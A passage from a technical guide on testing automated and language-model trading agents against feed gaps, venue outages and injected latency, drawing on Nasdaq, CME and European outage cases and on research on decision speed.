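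The fault also affected another kind of backup. Nasdaq publishes its main feed in two versions, one produced by specialised hardware and one by ordinary software, and suggests that firms using the hardware version can keep the software version as a fallback. A firm that took both versions from Carteret had four streams, an A and a B copy of each, and Nasdaq's alert covered all four.

Intermittent gaps are harder to detect than a complete outage because a timer that waits for silence may never expire. Biswas does not say how many messages were lost. If the A and B copies had each independently lost 5%, one message in 400 would have been missing from both. At 50,000 messages a second, that is 125 missing messages a second, any of which could leave a phantom order. If the losses had a shared cause, the two copies would probably have lost many of the same messages, which would make the damage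 worse.

A source told Biswas that the cause was a routine network problem and that trading was unaffected. A Nasdaq spokesperson also said trading was unaffected, according to 鲍 in *纳斯达克：新泽西设施网络故障致数据馈送中断，当日已恢复正常*. Nasdaq declared the data service normal at 2:25 pm, almost three hours after the alert. Continued trading offered little protection to an agent with a damaged order book, because the exchange would still execute any order the agent sent in response to a phantom order.

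A firm could have prepared for this with a test that damages every stream from one site. For the example system, the tester would discard 5% of the packets from all Carteret streams, starting just after the agent has bought its shares and before it has sold the futures. The fault should last at least 20 minutes, and replies to requests for missing messages should be slow, because other firms would be sending requests too. To pass, the handler must mark the book as incomplete within a second, and the agent must stop buying. The system should still sell the futures, since it only needs to know how many shares it owns to do so. It then connects to Chicago, loads a snapshot and checks the sequence numbers before trading resumes.

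The switch to Chicago may fail for ordinary reasons, such as a missing subscription or a blocked network connection. Even if it works, the data take a longer route, so a very fast agent may have to stay out of the market. The test should include the return to Carteret, which can create a new gap.

Industry-wide exercises may not test whether a firm can switch its data feed without also switching its orders. *Formal Testing*, from the exchange operator Cboe, announces a test on 24 October 2026 in which Cboe moves from its main site in Secaucus, New Jersey, to its backup site in Chicago. On 15 October, Nasdaq's clients had to switch their data to Chicago while trading continued as usual. A firm whose software can only switch data and orders together could pass Cboe's test but would have been unable to make the 15 October switch.

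### The consolidated feed failure of August 2013

The consolidated feed combines quotes and trades from all US exchanges. In 2013, a single processor run by Nasdaq produced this feed for Nasdaq-listed shares. According to the SEC, the US markets regulator, that processor could no longer handle incoming quotes on 22 August 2013, and Nasdaq halted trading in all its listed shares for more than three hours.

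Nasdaq traced the failure to a rival exchange, NYSE Arca, which had connected and disconnected more than 20 times and sent quotes with incorrect symbols. According to Nasdaq figures quoted in WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq Apologizes for Trading Disruption, Cites NYSE as Catalyst*, Arca's traffic exceeded 26,000 quote updates per second on each connection, compared with a tested capacity of 10,000 and a normal peak below 1,000. The overload exposed a software flaw that prevented the backup from taking over properly. A test that only switches off the main system in quiet conditions could miss such a flaw, so testers should also make the backup take over during an overload.

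Switching to a backup can work well when the fault affects only one site. The SEC describes a network hardware failure on 30 October 2014 that disrupted other consolidated feeds at their main data centre. The operator moved the feeds to a second centre, and normal processing resumed.

James Angel, a finance professor who sat on the boards of two other exchanges, wrote to the SEC less than two weeks after the 2013 failure. He notes in *Lessons learned from the NASDAQ Glitch* (Angel, 2013) that the exchanges' direct feeds apparently still worked. An agent using them would have seen normal prices but might not have known about the halt, because halt notices usually travelled over the consolidated feed that had failed. Some systems kept trading, and exchanges later cancelled trades made after 12:23:31 pm, including more than 2,800 in Nasdaq-100 shares.

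Cancelled trades can undo a hedge. The options exchange MIAX (2013) announced that it would cancel all trades in Nasdaq symbols from 12:18 pm until a few minutes later (its notice gives two different end times). A firm that bought shares at 12:20 and protected them with options on MIAX would have kept the shares and lost the protection. A resilience test can reproduce this by cancelling one side of a hedged position after both trades have gone through. The part of the system that tracks the agent's holdings has to process cancellation messages, although Nasdaq lets feed handlers ignore them if they only maintain an order book, since a cancelled trade doesn't change the current book.

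The restart needs its own test. NASDAQ OMX (2013) said it fixed the technical problem within 30 minutes and spent the remaining time coordinating an orderly reopening with other exchanges, regulators and market participants. According to notices in Mondo Visione's *Nasdaq Halts Trading In Stocks And Options* (2013), Nasdaq first cleared old quotes and planned to reopen a single share at about 3 pm. The others would follow at about 3:25 pm, after 15 minutes in which firms could post quotes but not trade. An agent should wait for the message that trading has restarted, because resuming as soon as prices return would be too early. Nasdaq also said it would not cancel open orders, so an order an agent placed at noon could execute more than three hours later, at a price chosen before the failure.

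## Trading venue outages

An agent that loses its connection to a venue may no longer know what it has traded itself, whereas one that loses its market data no longer knows what other traders are doing.

A venue's systems can fail separately. *Mechanisms for Trading Venues to Effectively Manage Electronic Trading Risks* (2015), a report by IOSCO, the international association of market regulators, lists the matching system, the gateways that carry messages to and from traders, the systems that send out data and confirmations, and the network inside the data centre. Nobody can trade if the matching system stops, but if only the confirmations stop, the venue keeps executing orders and the traders who sent them don't find out.

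### The unknown order

Suppose the example system trades ten times its usual size. The agent buys 10,000 shares at $100 each, for a total of $1 million, and sends an order to sell 100 futures as a hedge. The connection to the futures venue drops before a reply arrives, so the status of the order is unknown.

| | Agent does nothing | Agent sends the order again |
|---|---|---|
| The venue executed the first order | Hedged | $1 million short |
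| The first order never arrived | $1 million long | Hedged |

An unhedged position loses $20,000 if the price moves 2% against it, which means a fall for a long position or a rise for a short one.

The venue may also have executed part of the order. If it sold 40 futures and kept the offer for the other 60 in its order book, the agent is $600,000 long for now. Sending the whole order again could bring the total sold to 200.

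Until it is known whether an order was filled, the hard limits should count it both as filled and as unfilled. After one sale with an unknown outcome, the agent's position is somewhere between fully hedged and $1 million long. If it sends a second sale and again gets no reply, the range runs from $1 million short to $1 million long. A third sale could take the position to $2 million short, so a limit of $1.5 million in either direction would block that order. A limit that counts only confirmed trades would let the agent keep resending the sale.

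### Reconciliation before resending

When the connection returns, the gateway and the venue compare the sequence numbers of their messages, much as a feed handler does, and the venue resends any replies the gateway missed. The gateway then asks for the status of the order and a list of the firm's trades. Only then does the system calculate what it still has to do:

futures to sell = futures needed − futures already sold − futures still on offer

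If the venue executed the whole order, the answer is 100 − 100 − 0 = 0. If it sold 40 and still has 60 on offer, the answer is again 0. If the order never arrived, the answer is 100. If the agent wants to change the price of the 60 still on offer, it has to cancel the old offer and wait for the venue to confirm the cancellation before making a new one, because the old offer can still execute while the cancellation request is on its way.

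An order may still exist even if the venue replies "order not found." It may be waiting in a queue at the venue's gateway, or the database that answers the query may be behind the matching system. It is safer to request a cancellation anyway, wait, and query again. If the records still disagree after a set time, a person should call the venue.

Two runs test most of how an agent handles an order for 100 futures that gets no reply during an outage. In the first, the tester lets the venue simulator execute the order but discards the reply. In the second, the tester discards the order itself. The agent sees the same thing in both runs until it reconnects, when it should order no more futures in the first run and 100 in the second. An agent that resends the order without checking whether it was executed will pass the second run and fail the first, so testing only lost orders will miss the problem.

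### Protections and their tests

Each order carries an identifier that the sender chooses. If the venue rejects orders with repeated identifiers, the gateway can safely resend an order under its original identifier, because the venue will accept only one copy. When a language-model agent's order tool times out, the agent may call it again, and if the tool creates a new identifier for every call, the retry becomes a second order. The tool should therefore assign one identifier to each trading decision and reuse it for every attempt.

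The tester should restart the agent's software between the two attempts to see whether the identifier survives. If the software starts counting from 1 again, the venue may reject new orders as duplicates. Venues also differ in how long they keep identifiers and whether their backup site has the ones from the main site, so the tester should check both on the venue's test system.

With cancel-on-disconnect, the venue cancels a firm's open orders when the firm's connection drops. This prevents forgotten orders from executing at old prices, but it can't reverse a trade, and it also cancels hedging orders. In the example with 40 futures sold, it would cancel the other 60 and leave the agent $600,000 long.

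The tester should trigger cancel-on-disconnect in several ways, because the venue must first detect the lost connection. It detects a normal logout immediately. After a cut cable, a venue that waits for two missed one-second heartbeats will leave the orders in the market for about two seconds. If the agent freezes while its gateway keeps sending heartbeats, the connection still appears healthy, so the venue cancels nothing and only a timer on the firm's side can detect the freeze.

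Many venues also report a firm's executions over a second connection, in an independent record often called a drop copy. In the example, the drop copy could show that the sale of 100 futures went through even while the order line is down. If it shows no trade, the order may still have executed, because the record may be late or may have failed along with the order line. A good test delays the drop copy by 30 seconds and checks whether the system wrongly concludes that the order never executed.

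### Test cases for orders, closings and reopenings

| Fault | How to cause it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Orders rejected | Return an error for every order | Stop after a few attempts and treat the hedge as missing |
| Orders accepted but never confirmed | Execute the orders and discard the replies | Mark them as unknown and reconcile before resending |
| Data arrive but orders fail | Block only the order line | Open no position that needs this venue for its hedge |
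| Orders work but data fail | Block only the feed | Cancel open orders priced from the old book and keep existing hedges |
| Failure near the close | Cut the connection ten minutes before trading ends | Alert a person and follow a prepared plan for holding the position overnight |
| Reopening at a different price | Resume trading 3% lower | Discard earlier decisions and calculate new orders |

An outage that blocks orders but not data can mislead an agent because prices keep moving as usual. The agent may see a good trade and buy more shares that it can't hedge. An outage may also affect only the agent, or only a group of important traders. FIA's *New paper highlights the role of liquidity providers in efficient markets* (2024) describes a day in May 2023 when a partial outage shut liquidity providers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, out of a large European exchange that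 stayed open for others. According to Global Trading's *Markets without makers*, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was almost 14% wider than its 30-day average, and the quantity on offer at those prices fell to less than two-thirds of normal. An agent that was still connected would have seen a thinner order book but received no error message.

An outage near the close can disrupt the closing auction, which sets the official price that funds and many derivatives use. ESMA's *Final Report on market outages* (2023) advises national regulators to let exchanges postpone the auction until a fixed latest time, with about 30 minutes' notice. An agent that switches itself off at the usual hour would miss the postponed auction and keep its shares overnight. If no auction takes place, the exchange may use the last traded price or another substitute, so the test should also include a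 closing price that arrives late or comes from an unusual source.

The reopening test should include a realistic price change. Suppose the agent's unexecuted order was to sell futures at $99.95 or better, and trading resumes at $97. The order won't execute, and the agent has already lost $30,000 on its unhedged shares. Lowering the price to $97 may be right, but the agent should treat this as a new decision, based on current data and a reconciled position. The tester can then close the venue again after ten minutes. In three of the 12 European outages discussed below, trading resumed and then stopped again.

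### The outage model in flox

Flox, a toolkit for building and testing trading programs, offers one way to simulate venue outages. *Simulate venue downtime and reconnects*, published by its developers, explains that a tester can schedule an outage or let the simulator create random but repeatable ones, for example one every two days on average with a mean length of 30 seconds. The tester also chooses whether the simulator cancels all orders already in the book, keeps them all, or cancels only those above a certain age.

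The simulator can also create partial faults. It can block new orders while accepting cancellations, or the reverse. It can multiply the venue's reply times, and the documentation's example uses a factor of 50, which would turn 20 milliseconds into one second. It can also freeze the order book or shift the price when trading resumes.

During a total outage, the flox simulator stores the agent's new orders, changes and cancellations, then sends them in their original order when the venue returns. If an agent hedging $1 million of shares retries its sale of 100 futures every two seconds during a two-minute outage, flox stores 60 orders and sends them all at the reopening, for a total of $60 million in sales. According to the documentation, the store has no size limit and the burst can be huge.

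This makes flox good at exposing retry loops, but it would be a bad design for a live gateway. A live gateway should refuse new orders while it is disconnected, so that the agent has to decide again at the new price. It can still store cancellations, because a late one usually does little harm, and send them before anything else. In flox, cancellations wait behind older orders.

The model also can't produce an order that executes without the agent receiving a reply, because nothing the agent sends during a total outage reaches the matching engine. An agent that always assumes "no reply means no trade" would therefore be right every time in this simulator. To test reconciliation, the tester would have to change the code so that it executes an order and withholds the reply.

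Two other features make the agent's results look better than they should. When flox freezes the order book, it also executes orders against the frozen book, so an agent that buys at a stale price gets that price. At a real venue the order would be matched against the current book, and the mistake could cost money. A strategy can also query the simulator for whether the venue is up. Real agents have to infer that from missing replies and heartbeats, so a resilience test should switch this option off.

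### The CME outage of November 2025

CME Group runs one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. Its customers traded an average of 26.3 million contracts a day in October 2025, according to a Reuters report by Ahmed, Matthews and colleagues. CME's main systems are in a data centre that CyrusOne owns in Aurora, Illinois.

The data centre overheated on 27 November, the Thanksgiving holiday. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) report that CME told clients at 9:41 pm New York time that its futures and options markets had halted. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) cites a confidential report showing that CyrusOne first alerted clients, including CME, at 4:19 am Chicago time, more than 16 hours before the halt notice. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), CyrusOne later said that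 staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and that this error overloaded the cooling system.

*CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that CME didn't switch to its backup site because it expected a short outage. In a public statement that night, CME said staff were working to fix the problem "in the near term" (Shome, *CME Group Faces Data Centre-Related Outage*, 2025). Trading stopped in futures on shares, currencies, commodities and US government bonds, and prices on CME's currency platform EBS stopped updating. CME's European bond platform, BrokerTec, stayed open, according to Asianet Newsable.

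The outage affected more than orders at CME. Clancy (2025), in *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients*, reports that it also disrupted clearers, the firms that stand between traders and the exchange's clearing house. A trader who depends on a clearer can lose access to the market even if the trader's own systems are working. CME also publishes Term SOFR, a set of interest-rate benchmarks calculated from futures prices. The DESK's *CME Group outage boosts FMX's case, BofA says* reports that CME gave its first update on these rates more than eight hours after the first halts.

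CME reopened its futures and options at 8:30 am New York time on 28 November, almost 11 hours after the notice. MNI's *ENERGY* reports that CME cancelled all orders valid only for that day and kept the longer-lasting orders it had already acknowledged. An agent waiting for a day order to complete its hedge therefore no longer had that order. The status of a longer-lasting order without an acknowledgement was unknown, so its owner needed to check it before sending another.

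Markets also recovered at different speeds. Finance News Network's *CME resumes trading after data-center cooling failure halts global futures markets* reports that share futures were fully open at 8:30 am, while bond, metal and currency trading returned gradually and traders still saw delays in contracts linked to government bonds.

For an agent that trades London shares and hedges them with CME futures, the outage would have covered the first five and a half hours of the London trading day. A test based on it would block the hedge for that long, send a notice promising an early repair, cancel all outstanding day orders at the end, and reopen the contracts at different times. The agent should stop buying shares as soon as it can't hedge them. If it keeps buying while it waits for the promised repair, it may add unhedged shares all morning.

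A shared supplier can affect several venues at once. In May 2026 a cooling fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing capacity to other companies, slowed the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. An agent gains little from a backup exchange if both exchanges rent servers in the same building, and the agent itself may run there too. A slow venue is harder to handle than a closed one, because it may confirm an order just after the agent has timed out and sent another. The test should therefore slow down every component that uses the supplier, starting with delays slightly longer than the agent's time limit for a reply.

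### Whether trading moves to other venues

Rerouting orders elsewhere has mostly failed as a response to outages in Europe, even though large shares often trade on several venues. Degryse, Hagströmer and Landsberg (2025), in *Market Fragmentation*, studied 12 outages at European main exchanges between 2018 and 2024, lasting from one hour to more than five. They measured trading on each main exchange and its four largest rivals, and compared the affected shares with similar shares whose main exchange stayed open.

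Rival venues stayed open during the main exchange's outage, but total turnover fell by 96%, from €12 billion to €0.5 billion. The average gap between the best buying and selling prices grew from 0.13% to 1.46%. Those who still traded paid a much smaller gap of 0.24%, compared with 0.11% in normal times, probably because most people traded only when they found a decent price. Trading conditions remained worse than usual for up to two hours after the main exchange reopened.

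Shares that normally traded on more venues did no better, nor did those with one large rival to the main exchange. More surprisingly, conditions worsened most in shares with the most signs of smart order routing, which uses software to choose the best venue for each order. Degryse and colleagues suggest that these programs depend on data from the main exchange and fail when it is lost. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred such routing from nearly simultaneous trades on different venues, and shares with more of these trades may differ in other ways. A firm can easily test its own router by switching off both the main exchange's data feed and its order line.

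Regulators have put more weight on traders' uncertainty about their orders. ESMA found that trading on rival venues fell by the same proportion as on the main exchange, and concluded that poor communication contributed "decisively", since traders didn't know the status of their orders or when trading would resume. IOSCO's *Market Outages* (2024), based on a survey of 24 regulators, also lists uncertainty about orders among the reasons trading doesn't move to other venues, along with doubts about fair prices and the cost of connecting to those venues. The results of Degryse and colleagues suggest that better information about orders would solve only part of the problem, because the damage to trading conditions almost doubled when the main exchange also failed to produce an opening price.

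The US has coped better in at least one case. Degryse and colleagues cite an earlier study of a New York Stock Exchange outage in July 2015, when trading costs, measured by the effective spread, rose by only 17%. IOSCO found more rerouting in places with a consolidated feed, which gives traders a common price when one exchange is down. The feed is a plausible explanation for the US result, but the countries differ in other ways, and the failure of August 2013 showed that a fault in the feed can itself stop trading.

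A firm can turn this evidence into a rule for when an agent may reroute. Suppose the agent holds $1 million of unhedged shares, has no unknown orders, and wants to sell on a rival venue during an outage. Selling costs about half the gap between the best prices, which is $7,300 at 1.46%, compared with $650 on a normal day. A large order would cost more because few shares are on offer. If the share typically moves 2% in a 6.5-hour day, its typical move over *t* hours is roughly:

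typical move = 2% × √(t / 6.5)

That is about $3,200 on the position in ten minutes and $13,600 in three hours, which is close to the median length of the European outages. Selling is an expensive way to avoid ten minutes of risk, but it may be worthwhile if the outage is likely to last all morning. The comparison is rough because the cost of selling is certain, while the price may move in the agent's favour. The agent also doesn't know at the start how long the outage will last, and the CME case is a reason to distrust the first estimate.

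By default, the agent should not reroute an order whose status is unknown. As in the first example, sending the hedge to another venue could leave it $1 million short if the first order was executed. In a long outage, a person may decide to hedge part of the position. If *p* is the probability that the venue executed the first order, hedging a share of 1 − *p* elsewhere gives the lowest average squared exposure. At *p* = 80%, the firm would hedge $200,000 and end up either $200,000 short or $800,000 long. However, *p* is mostly a guess until the venue replies.

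After an outage, a venue may take a while to report the status of orders. ESMA's guidance asks venues to provide information on orders "ideally within one hour" of the first notice, in a machine-readable format. It also recommends at least 15 minutes' notice before an order-book venue reopens, and allows venues to offer a purge, meaning the removal of all orders from the book. A test should leave an order's status unknown for at least an hour, then purge the book without sending a separate cancellation message for each order. An agent that waits for those messages will continue to treat its orders as open.

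IOSCO's survey counted 42 outages at main share exchanges from 2018 to 2022, with the yearly number falling from 16 to three. Software problems caused most of them. One outage began when a member of the exchange sent an invalid instruction, and another when a surge of messages congested the trading system. An agent that resends orders in a tight loop can therefore worsen the fault it is reacting to.

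### The annual industry test

US financial firms jointly rehearse the loss of main sites each autumn. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, organises the futures test, and SIFMA, which represents securities firms, has run a similar one, often on the same date. In the futures test, described in FIA's *Business Continuity in Futures Markets* (2018), exchanges and clearing houses typically run from their backup sites on a Saturday. Firms connect, send a few orders, receive the resulting trades and pass them to their risk systems. Each exchange supplies a script that determines which products and functions the firms test.

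In October 2017, 66 firms took part in a test with 24 exchanges, clearing houses and other operators. The success rate, measured by completion of the test script, ranged from 83% to 100% depending on the exchange. Most problems were mundane, such as wrong network addresses and missing passwords. Some weekend staff didn't have access to the programs they needed. Firms with computers inside an exchange's main data centre also had trouble when the exchange moved to its backup site. Any of these problems could keep a firm out of the market during a real outage.

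The test reveals little about an agent's decisions, because the script determines the orders and the agent doesn't have to choose between waiting, resending and rerouting. The exchanges are already running from their backup sites when the session begins, so the test doesn't cover orders that are in progress when a main site fails. FIA also says the test isn't meant to examine unusually high volume or volatility. During the CME outage, the main site failed and CME didn't switch to its backup, so a firm that had rehearsed only the switch would have had no practice for the hours before trading resumed.

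If the exchange allows it, a firm can run part of the missing test itself during the mock session. It can disconnect its gateway just after sending an order, reconnect, and check whether the agent requests the order's status before sending another. The prices will still be artificial, but the identifiers, confirmations and recovery messages will come from the exchange's own backup systems.

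## Latency injection

Latency is the time between an event and the system learning of it or acting on it. Latency injection deliberately increases this delay without deleting or altering any message. A slow connection is harder to recognise than a broken one because every message still arrives and nothing returns an error.

### Where the delay occurs

*The Cost of Latency in High-Frequency Trading* (Moallemi and Sağlam, 2013) lists three delays: the time data take to reach the trader, the time the trader takes to decide, and the time the order takes to reach the market. A resilience test should also include delays in the venue's confirmations.

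Suppose the example system owns 1,000 shares, hedged with ten futures, and has an open offer to sell the shares at $100.01. The price jumps to $100.10, so the agent needs to cancel the offer before another trader accepts it. The tester adds a two-second delay at one point at a time.

| Delayed part | What happens |
|---|---|
| Incoming data | The agent still sees the old price, and another trader buys the shares, which costs about $90. The price check sees the old price too. |
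| Decision | The loss is the same, but the data are current, so a separate program could have cancelled the offer. |
| Outgoing orders | The loss is the same, but the system knows that its offer is too cheap and can hold back other orders. |
| Confirmations | The cancellation arrives in time and nothing is lost. For two seconds, the agent doesn't know whether it still owns the shares. |

The late confirmation creates a risk if the agent guesses whether its sale went through. If it wrongly assumes that it has sold the shares and buys back the futures, it holds $100,000 of unhedged shares.

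Moallemi and Sağlam treat the round trip as a single delay, since a trader can't tell how much of it occurs in each direction. That is enough to price one sell order. A tester who controls both ends can and should test each direction separately, because a system can survive a two-second delay in one direction and fail under the same delay in the other.

Decision delay also needs a careful definition. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models playing video games, distinguishes response latency (from observation to answer) from action age (from observation to the moment the action takes effect). If a trading model answers after 20 seconds and its order takes another three seconds to reach the venue, the response latency is 20 seconds and the action age is 23. If the price was already a second old when the model read it, the order is based on a price that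 is 24 seconds old by the time it reaches the venue.

### Fixed delays, random delays and queues

A fixed delay, such as 50 milliseconds on every message, is the easiest kind to inject. It is also the easiest for the agent to handle, because messages stay in order and developers can tune the agent to the delay.

Random delay separates orders that were sent together, which can cost money. *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* (2022) describes a trader who splits a purchase between a large and a small exchange, and whose order happens to reach the small one first. A faster trader sees the price rise there, buys on the large exchange, and sells at a higher price when the delayed order arrives. The example system has a similar weakness whenever its share and futures orders travel over separate lines.

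Queues cause much of the delay in real systems. If messages arrive at random and a program takes a varying time over each, the average time a message spends waiting and being processed is, in the simplest queueing model:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

A feed handler that can process 10,000 messages a second takes 0.2 milliseconds per message, including time in the queue, when 5,000 arrive each second. At 9,000 it takes 1 millisecond, and at 9,900 it takes 10. Above 10,000 the queue keeps growing. After five seconds at 12,000 messages a second, 10,000 messages are waiting, which is a one-second delay. If traffic then drops to 9,000, the handler needs ten seconds to catch up.

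Realistic delay rises with market activity, because traders send the most messages when prices move fastest. The data are therefore oldest when old data do the most damage. A test that adds 50 milliseconds on a quiet morning does not reproduce these conditions.

Averages and percentiles can hide a few long delays. Suppose 990 of a day's 1,000 orders take 1 millisecond and ten take two seconds. The average is about 21 milliseconds, and the 99th percentile, the delay that 99% of orders stay within, is only 1 millisecond. If a surge in traffic caused the ten delays, the agent probably sent those orders while prices were moving most. The tester should therefore report the worst delay and what the agent was doing at the time.

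The measuring program can also undercount slow periods. If it is set to send a probe every ten milliseconds but waits for each reply before sending the next, a ten-second stall produces one slow measurement instead of about 1,000.

### Reordered messages and wrong clocks

Messages can arrive out of order when they take different routes. If an order and its cancellation travel over two connections, the cancellation can arrive first. The venue replies that it has no such order, and a moment later the order arrives and stays in the book. A test should produce this sequence and check that the system rechecks the order's status before treating it as gone.

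Market data can arrive out of order for the same reason. A handler that receives message 5,003 before 5,002 should wait briefly before it declares a gap, because the missing message may be only a fraction of a millisecond behind. Waiting too long adds more delay.

Clock errors are harder to notice because the handler calculates a message's age by subtracting the venue's timestamp from its own time. If the handler's clock is 200 milliseconds slow, a message that is 250 milliseconds old seems 50 milliseconds old and passes a 100-millisecond limit. If the clock is 200 milliseconds fast, the handler rejects fresh data and the system stops for no reason. The tester can shift the clock by a known amount in each direction, then make it jump backwards during a run. Timers for silence and unanswered orders should use a counter that only moves forward, so a clock correction can't restart or skip them.

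### The cost of waiting

Assuming 30% annual volatility and 252 trading days of 6.5 hours, one standard deviation of price movement over *t* seconds is:

typical move = 30% × √(t / (252 × 23,400))

The results are usually given in basis points. A basis point is 0.01%, or one cent on a $100 share.

| Delay | Typical move | On a $1 million position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.4 basis points | $39 |
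| 1 second | 1.2 basis points | $124 |
| 10 seconds | 4 basis points | $391 |
| 60 seconds | 10 basis points | $957 |
| 240 seconds | 19 basis points | $1,914 |

The example share has a two-cent gap between its best buying and selling prices. The typical price move reaches two cents after about 2.6 seconds, so an agent that takes longer to decide can easily lose more to the price change than it pays to cross the gap.

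The price can also move in the agent's favour, so these figures are not expected losses. With an open offer, though, the good and bad moves don't cancel out, because other traders are keenest to accept it when the market has moved against the agent.

The formula also assumes a random walk with constant volatility, in which each second's movement is independent of the last. In a crash, volatility may be five times higher. If queues also lengthen a delay from 0.1 to 10 seconds, the typical move grows 50-fold, from 0.4 to about 20 basis points. Even this estimate is too low if the price keeps falling, because the loss then grows in proportion to time instead of its square root. In one of Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes, modelled on the US flash crash of 2010, the price fell 9.2% in about five minutes. At an even pace, that is about 7.4% in 240 seconds, almost 40 times the figure in the table.

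### Models of the cost of latency

Moallemi and Sağlam calculate the cost for a trader who has to sell one share within a few seconds. The trader can sell immediately at the best bid, or ask for more and wait for an impatient buyer. Such a buyer will pay up to *δ* above the bid, where *δ* is the normal gap between the best prices. Without latency, the trader keeps the offer exactly *δ* above the bid. With a latency of *Δt*, the bid may drop before a new price takes effect, which leaves the offer too expensive. The trader therefore asks for a little less and gives up some income. As a fraction of what patient selling would have earned, the loss is approximately:

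latency cost = (σ√Δt / δ) × √ln(δ² / (2πσ²Δt))

Here *σ√Δt* is the typical price move during the delay. On 4 January 2010, Goldman Sachs shares had a bid-ask gap of 5.8 cents and a daily volatility of $1.92, which is equivalent to 0.89 cents over 500 milliseconds. The formula gives a cost of 21% for that delay. Moallemi and Sağlam report that the cost falls by about three-quarters, from about 20% at 500 milliseconds to about 5% at 5 milliseconds.

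The formula holds only for short delays. For the example share with its two-cent gap, the logarithm turns negative beyond about 0.4 seconds and the formula gives no result, so it cannot be used for an agent that takes 20 seconds to decide.

The model also leaves out competition between traders. Chicago Booth's *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading* summarises research on races, in which several firms react to the same event and the fastest gets the trade. The average race is worth only about half a price tick, but races add roughly 0.5 basis points to the cost of trading. Prices barely move in one millisecond, yet a delay that short can lose an agent every race, and a simulator without fast rivals will not capture that loss.

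The delay a market maker (a trader that continuously offers to buy and sell) can tolerate depends on who it trades with. In the model in *Optimal Market Making in the Presence of Latency* (Gao and Wang, 2018), a delayed market maker can still expect a profit if uninformed traders accept its offers often enough relative to how often the price jumps, and if it trades for long enough. A delay found to be safe for one stock may therefore be too long for another.

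Delay can also change which action is best. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk and the Role of Latency* (2016) finds that latency makes order imbalance less useful as a signal, since a forecast does little for a trader who can't cancel in time. *Interpretable ML for High-Frequency Execution* (2023) recommends penalizing quotes that try to beat the best price in the book, because another trader may improve that price before the order arrives.

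### Learning under delay

A reinforcement-learning agent trained without latency learns that cancellations work instantly. Suppose it makes a decision every 100 milliseconds and a confirmation takes 300 milliseconds. It sees 1,000 unhedged shares and sells ten futures. The confirmation hasn't arrived by the next decision, so the agent still sees 1,000 unhedged shares and may sell another ten futures. Its inputs need to include its unconfirmed orders for it to learn to wait.

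*Resolving Latency and Inventory Risk in Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a market maker called RELAVER, trained in a simulator with random delays of at least 30 milliseconds (the paper gives the upper limit as both 80 and 100). RELAVER receives its queue of submitted orders as input and chooses each order's price, size and time in the market. In 59 days of data on four Chinese share-index contracts, it earned more than each of five other methods. On one contract, it earned about 10% more than the next-best method, with an average position about a fifth as large.

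This is weak evidence about delay, because the main experiments never vary it. They compare whole trading methods, and much of RELAVER's advantage comes from parts other than its handling of delay. Without its trend forecaster, for example, its average position on that contract triples. The simulator also matches orders in batches every 500 milliseconds, the same interval at which the agent acts. If the two are synchronized, an order that arrives 100 milliseconds late enters the same batch as one that arrives on time.

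*Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) tested different delays in trading shares of Ping An Bank. Delay hurt the strategies with fixed parameters, while the learned agent did best at a delay close to the horizon used in its pretraining. The result covers only one stock, but it is a good reason to test a trained agent at delays both shorter and longer than those it trained with.

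### Speed against accuracy in language models

Many simulators pause while a language model generates a decision. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng et al., 2025), a study of agents in simulated rescue tasks, warns that this can overstate performance. Its remedy is to measure how long the model took and advance the simulator by the same amount. In a replay with 24 order events a second, a 20-second decision should move the market forward by 480 events before the order takes effect.

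Pan and colleagues ran the same game tasks with the clock stopped during each response and with it running. GPT-6.1-sol, a language model that took about 19 seconds per response, beat the much faster decision model Jev in five of six game types when the games paused. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Games are a loose analogy for trading, since a trader can usually choose to do nothing, whereas a game character left without instructions can run into a wall. But the paired design suits trading well, because the difference in results between a paused and a running market, with everything else the same, shows the effect of the agent's thinking time.

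Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, tested the trade-off between speed and accuracy in a trading simulation called HFTBench. They used Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and sped them up by storing their numbers with fewer bits, which also makes the answers less accurate. Each agent started with $10,000 and traded Nvidia and Amazon shares on data from 5 August 2024.

| Model | Response time | Result for the day |
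|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 16-bit | 1,302 ms | +17.20% |
| 14 billion, 8-bit | 801 ms | +23.14% |
| 14 billion, 8-bit with 20% of layers at 4-bit | 713 ms | +26.52% |
| 14 billion, 8-bit with 40% of layers at 4-bit | 623 ms | +12.93% |
| 7 billion, 16-bit | 619 ms | −3.28% |
| 7 billion, 8-bit | 394 ms | −12.94% |
| 7 billion, mostly 8-bit | 386 ms | −7.25% |

The large model benefited from more speed until it lost too much accuracy. The smaller model was faster in every version and lost money. Kang and colleagues conclude that speed doesn't help an agent that makes poor decisions, and can make it lose faster.

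The exact figures are not very reliable. They cover two shares on one day, when share markets around the world fell sharply. The last two rows differ by only 8 milliseconds but by almost six percentage points, which suggests that chance plays a large part. The simulator also uses a fixed formula to give faster agents better prices, so the reward for speed is an assumption of the experiment.

Some designs avoid part of the trade-off. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a fast model handles routine decisions and passes difficult ones to a slower model. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) runs fast and slow reasoning side by side, and reports that the advantage of this approach grows as the available time shrinks. It measures time by the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model produces. This makes runs repeatable on any hardware but leaves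 out delays from a model provider's busy servers, which a resilience test should include.

Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol do the slow reasoning only between attempts. It analyzed Jev's mistakes and wrote instructions for Jev, which raised Jev's average score to 24.19 without slowing its play.

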